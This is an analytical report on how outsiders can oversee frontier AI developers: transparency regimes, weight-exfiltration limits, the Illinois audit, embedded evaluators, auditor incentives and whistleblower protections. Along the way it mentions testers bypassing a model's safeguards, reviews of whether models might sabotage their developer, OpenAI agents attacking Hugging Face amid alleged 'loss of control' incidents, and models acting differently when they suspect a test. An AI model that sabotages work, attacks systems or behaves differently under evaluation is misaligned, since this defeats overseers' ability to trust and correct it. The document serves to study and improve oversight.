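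To protect the weights, the research centres would be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data a second. People would bid for access to this connection, and everything sent through it would go into a public database. One megabyte a second is roughly 86 gigabytes a day, which is ample for code and reports. A thief with the whole connection would need almost 12 days to send out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. If he could hide the weights in only 1% of the traffic, he would need more than three years. The limit would slow a theft, but someone would still have to notice it.

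The plan protects weights better than it protects some of the other hazardous information in the first table. It would withhold a little other sensitive information, but if the code for monitoring models counted as research, attackers and misbehaving models could study it. The results of dangerous biology tests raise the same problem. Total transparency would need more exceptions than weights and data, and somebody would have to choose them.

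### Secret projects or poor oversight?

The choice between these regimes depends mainly on whether secret AI projects or badly informed regulators are more dangerous. The project thinks badly informed regulators are. Under Plan A, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too risky, which training methods to ban, and whether a company's argument that its system is safe is sound. If companies kept the facts to themselves, their own employees would be the best-informed advisers, and those employees have a lot to lose from strict decisions.

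Officials could ask rival companies to check each other's work, which would help because each has a reason to expose a reckless competitor. But all of them would benefit from light regulation. Publishing the research would let university scientists, journalists and foreign experts find mistakes too. Courts and legislators could also see whether a regulator was treating a company unfairly. Publication would also make it much harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that armies or ministries relied on.

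However, a secret project could copy every published method, though not the chips. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the Plan A team's estimate that China, if it began a year before the agreement, could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. Team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very unsure.

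If the open developers made their methods ten times more efficient, and a secret project got 67% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, which is the guess for total transparency, its own methods would become about 4.7 times more efficient. With 47%, the guess for filtered transparency, they would become about three times more efficient. Total transparency would therefore make the secret project's chips about 1.6 times as effective as filtered transparency would. That is a real gain, but even at the top of the estimated range the project would have only about a seventieth of the world's computing power. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that a covert effort using smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

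However, a secret project might not need to keep up. The same reader notes that the middle estimate for its hardware equals about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them. That could be enough if somebody discovered a far more efficient way to train AI. Another reader, responding to *AI 2040*, objects to the plan mainly because he expects researchers to find and publish a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would rather limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime. He points out that the United States has long restricted knowledge about military radar and nuclear weapons.

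Much depends on whether a breakthrough could work on modest hardware, which is still unsettled. One reader replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only with a great deal of computing power, which would make such a breakthrough unlikely, but gives no evidence for the figure. Another points out that if American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the breakthrough anyway, and each could use it in secret. Keeping methods from the public would stop criminals and smaller countries from using them, but not the two governments most able to cheat.

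The project's main answer is to develop fewer new methods that could leak. Under Plan A, the world would keep building data centres while the two governments tightly limited improvements in algorithms. Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use them for AI research if the agreement collapsed. By then everyone would also know the same methods, so the race would be as close as the one Bostrom feared. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests studying a version that limits chips instead.

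### Would shared methods end the race?

The project also argues that companies would have little reason to race if they had to share every discovery. Its example is "neuralese", its term for model reasoning in a form people can't read. Many researchers would prefer to keep models' reasoning readable, because readable reasoning helps people notice when something is wrong. But each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does so first. With total transparency, each company could see that its rivals weren't working on it, and would know that they would immediately get any method it developed.

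Having to share discoveries would weaken a company's incentive to make them, though it might not remove it. If five companies each expected to spend $2 billion on computing over the next few years, a discovery that cut that cost by a fifth would save each of them $400 million. If the research cost $600 million and the discoverer had to share the result, it would lose $200 million, so no company would pay for the research alone, even though the five together would save $2 billion. If the research cost only $100 million, any of them would still gain by doing it. Sharing would also remove the discoverer's chance to use its lower costs to undercut its rivals and take their customers.

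Companies would still compete for chips and customers, and on whatever the rules let them keep secret. They would probably put more effort into improving their training data, since some of it would stay closed. Sharing would also reduce the commercial reward for discovering a safety method, but that matters less, because most of the benefit of safer AI already goes to other people. Many more scientists would be able to do safety research on the newest models.

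### Research that nobody wants to be seen doing

The project concedes that total transparency, like other duties to publish, could discourage companies from running tests that might make them look bad. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps a few other companies would see the results, so a company's staff would have less to fear.

Under total transparency, outsiders could partly make up for a test the company didn't run by buying computing time and running it themselves. But they would have to think of the test and find the money. The staff who work with a model every day are often the first to notice something odd, and if they stopped writing down their suspicions, outsiders wouldn't find those suspicions in the public database.

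Political opposition may be a bigger obstacle. The leading companies would lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Companies might also demand compensation, as Monsanto did when the government published its data, and the sums could be very large. Developers that had fallen behind would have more reason to support the plan. The METR evaluator in Planned Obsolescence strongly favours total transparency but expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside audits.

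### What the conclusion depends on

The case for total research transparency needs four things to be true:

- the United States and China make an agreement that slows AI development, and can check that the other side is keeping it;
- a secret project would be held back by its lack of chips, even with the best published methods;
- outside experts would actually study the published research, and governments would act on what they found;
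- companies could keep weights secure while publishing almost everything about how they made them.

The agreement matters most because it would let a developer pause without having a lead and would keep chips away from secret projects. If one American company published all its methods today, it would give up its lead and help every other developer, including careless ones, without learning anything about their work in return. Bostrom's warning about close races would then fully apply.

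Researchers could do most now to settle whether the second condition holds. If dangerous AI will need enormous data centres for many years, inspectors can find the places where people might build it, and publishing methods is a tolerable risk. But if a clever enough method would run on a few thousand chips, publishing it could be as irreversible as publishing the weights.

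## Can outsiders check a company's claims without seeing its secrets?

A company can keep its methods from the public and still show them to a few people who report what they find. Everyone else then has to trust those people instead of the company, so it matters how much they see, what they may publish and who can overrule them. The table lists five such arrangements, roughly in order of access.

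| Arrangement | What the checker sees | What the public may read | Who can hold something back | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to a regulator | What the company puts in its summary | Usually only anonymised yearly summaries | The company, then the state | Officials can ask questions or sue |
| Testing by a government institute | The model and sometimes its safeguards | Whatever the institute publishes | The institute; the company can also decline the test | The company may fix the problem |
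| Outside review of a risk report | The full report and answers to questions | The review, with redactions | The company | A public disagreement |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Records and controls that bear on the company's legal duties | A redacted report and a summary | The company | Recommendations and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, tools and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluator's report, with redactions | The company | Public criticism and sometimes a warning to the board |

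### Reports and tests for governments

An official who receives a summary can compare it with the company's other statements, but can seldom tell what the summary leaves out. The EU's Code of Practice requires somewhat more than California's SB 53, since a model report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose.

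Government institutes can test a model themselves. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused. Anthropic had released the model a month earlier. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it no power to delay a release.

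It is much harder to prove through testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to prove that it has one. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. The center said it could not reliably judge the model's riskiest abilities without testing the final version and training it further itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this caveat and describes METR's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as pilots of informal procedures. The companies gave METR free computing credits.

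### Reviewing the company's own argument

Since 2025 METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, which lets it check the company's reasoning as well as the model's behaviour. The first review covered a report on whether a model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) read the full draft and the public version, asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Both documents were revised several times during the process, which probably made the report better but also meant that METR was judging a report it had helped to improve.

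Later reviews drew on material that the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a report from February 2026, used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the report's public version. In its review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. The public still couldn't read the redacted passages, but it had a second opinion on whether Anthropic had a good reason to remove them.

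The most useful review so far was partly unfavorable to the company. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the review. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on that material, but it could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

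Reviews like these depend on the company's goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies in which METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public. One reader commented that, according to a footnote in the report, a company could leave the process at any time without anyone being told. If so, the public would mostly read about companies that expected to do well.

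### How the Illinois audit works

From 2028, large frontier developers won't be able to leave quietly, at least in Illinois. Levi and colleagues list the audit's six steps in their summary of the act.

1. The company hires an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.
2. The auditor must have shown competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards.
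3. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the act, and assesses the internal controls that are supposed to make it do so.
4. The auditor's report states whether the company has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
5. The company redacts the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes the redacted copy with a summary and sends it to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.
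6. The Attorney General decides whether to sue. The company must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

The audit tests whether a company follows its rules, not whether its model is safe. Suppose a company's framework requires it to ask every new model 200 biology questions and have a committee review the score before release. The auditor finds the test record and the committee's minutes, dated before the launch, and reports that the company complied. The model might still help someone make a pathogen if the questions were too easy. The company could also fail the audit with a harmless model if the committee met a day late.

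Internal controls are routines that make a rule hard to break, such as requiring two employees to approve every copy of the weights. Auditors normally check a sample of the records. If 50 out of 1,000 approvals lacked a second signature, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them more than a third of the time, while a sample of 60 would do so only about 4% of the time. A clean report is therefore much easier to judge if it states how many records the auditor checked, and a company has little reason to redact that number.

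The audit also covers only what the act requires. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with California's law. If it does the same in Illinois, the auditor may never examine the policy's more ambitious promises.

One question, raised in a Korea Times column (2026), is who will do this work. The act bars a company from hiring an auditor it shares a financial interest with, but doesn't set up a licence, register or disciplinary body for auditors. Accounting firms know how to test controls but employ few people who understand frontier models, while research groups such as METR have the opposite problem. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, to give auditors some practice and let companies fix weaknesses before anyone has to report them. The rules could also change by then. Miller (2026), in *Illinois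 AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*, reports that technology lobbyists planned to work with legislators on changes before the act takes effect.

California's two audit bills of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, address part of this gap, because AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. Illinois would have a yearly audit but no register, so a developer could hire an auditor from California's register for its Illinois audit as evidence that the auditor is competent. California itself would apparently have no compulsory yearly audit.

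### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has recorded, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look at what its staff are doing now. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

On 29 September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its wording is loose enough that an outside consultant who tests a few controls and a team with free access to the office could both count as independent assessors.

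Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds, however, that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

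METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions, but they see less than METR does. Those in the lowest tier need approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

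OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, so outsiders can compare those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks from early December |
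| What they see | Most internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before serious talks with anyone else | Approved researchers |
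| Company's control over the report | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether the redactions were justified | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | What OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

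Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for two days. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. This right prevents a silent cover-up, but readers who learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something can't tell whether it was trivial.

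Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only on released models, which outsiders already know more about. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can halt a release, so a bad result could have consequences even if the public never hears of it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

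The other two assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will choose its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

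Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see staff discuss a problem that no formal report mentions. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These answers are fair for a first attempt, but the test will be whether evaluators get more access in the second round, which Transluce expects in early 2027.

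Access is of limited use without enough time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team that stayed for months could check more of the material by hand.

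But each evaluator also gives thieves another way to reach a company's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other developers, though it says it will try to share these details when the question is important enough.

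Anthropic's evaluators have less independence and power than the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the two. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the visit, and the examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change. Anthropic decides whether to invite its evaluator METR back, and METR can only publish its findings.

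By the end of November, OpenAI's pilots did not seem to have produced any reports. California may learn more through the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, because a court can order the company to give the state documents that it could refuse to give an evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

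### Who pays the checker?

Outside checkers have a reason to be lenient whenever the company pays for the arrangement or can end it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the factory's business.

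Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. For the chosen half, the researchers

- assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
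- sent engineers to measure a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes again;
- in the second year, paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than the auditors' characters. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

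The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements caused most of the effect. AI evaluators mostly work without any of the three.

| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who checks the work again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central fund | Engineers, on a random sample |
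| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Nobody routinely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member | Nobody pays a fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Nobody routinely |

The nonprofits are in a better position than Gujarat's old auditors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it would survive if a company stopped working with it. But it would lose access to that company's systems, which an evaluator may value as much as a fee.

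Illinois could copy the central fund fairly easily. Its emergency agency can already charge large developers fees that split the cost of administering the act among them. Legislators could let the agency collect the auditors' pay in the same way and choose the auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because very few groups can evaluate a frontier model and some of them have worked closely with the companies.

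Some repeat checks would be easier for AI than for smoke, which disperses before a second engineer can measure it. A company can store the exact version of a model that the first team tested, and a second team can ask it the same questions a month later. But no instrument can repeat a judgement about whether a company's argument for safety is sound. Two honest experts might disagree, so a regulator would find it hard to punish either for being wrong.

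### Letting only the result out

Outsiders can check some claims without sending a trusted person to inspect the company. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes ways to let people use information for one agreed purpose without making it available to them for any other.

Suppose a tester wants to ask a company's model 500 questions about making pathogens. The tester won't share the questions, because the company could train the model to avoid them, and the company won't share the model's weights. They agree on a short program that asks the model each question, grades its answers and counts the dangerous answers.

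The program runs in a sealed area of a chip in the company's data centre, which neither side can look into. The questions and the weights enter it in encrypted form. The chip computes separate fingerprints of the questions, the weights and the program. Each fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters what it was computed from, even by a single question or weight. The chip then releases one statement, for example that the model with this fingerprint gave dangerous answers to 31 of the 500 questions. It signs the statement with a key that only it holds, so anyone can check that nobody edited the number afterwards.

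The two sides have to limit how often the program runs, because if the tester could submit one question at a time, she would learn exactly which steps towards a pathogen the model can explain. The two sides must also agree who may change the program later, because a small change could make it release the answers themselves.

If the chip is sound, the signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. This would have helped the Alignment Research Center in 2023, since it would have been obvious that the version it tested was not the one OpenAI released. But the statement doesn't prove that

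- the company's customers or engineers use the model with that fingerprint, unless the systems that run it are checked in the same way;
- the 500 questions cover the real danger, or the program grades the answers correctly;
- the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

The method also finds only what somebody thought to ask about, whereas an evaluator who reads transcripts may come across a kind of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Structured transparency therefore suits narrow claims that people want to check often, such as the claim that a model still refuses a fixed set of requests after each update.

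### What employees can tell outsiders

Staff already have the access that outsiders lack. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

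The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them about AI was legal. They asked companies for four things: no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; a culture that allows open criticism; and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

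The laws in California and Illinois now grant part of this. Companies may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making protected reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's could no longer block those reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In California, the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its directors about reports at least every quarter. Briefing directors this way could have mattered at OpenAI in 2023, when the board depended on the chief executive for most of its information. Anonymity may not protect someone who reports a test result that only four people have seen.

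The letter also asked companies not to punish staff who go public when other routes fail, but neither act protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. The acts are less clear about former employees, who made up most of the letter's signatories.

Legislators probably didn't foresee the gap in whistleblower protection that embedded evaluators create. An evaluator from METR or Apollo isn't an employee of the developer, so the acts probably don't protect her if she reports an alarming discovery to the state against the company's wishes. The acts also don't list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely report. If an OpenAI engineer isn't on Apollo's approved list, Apollo would also have to tell OpenAI before having a serious conversation with her.
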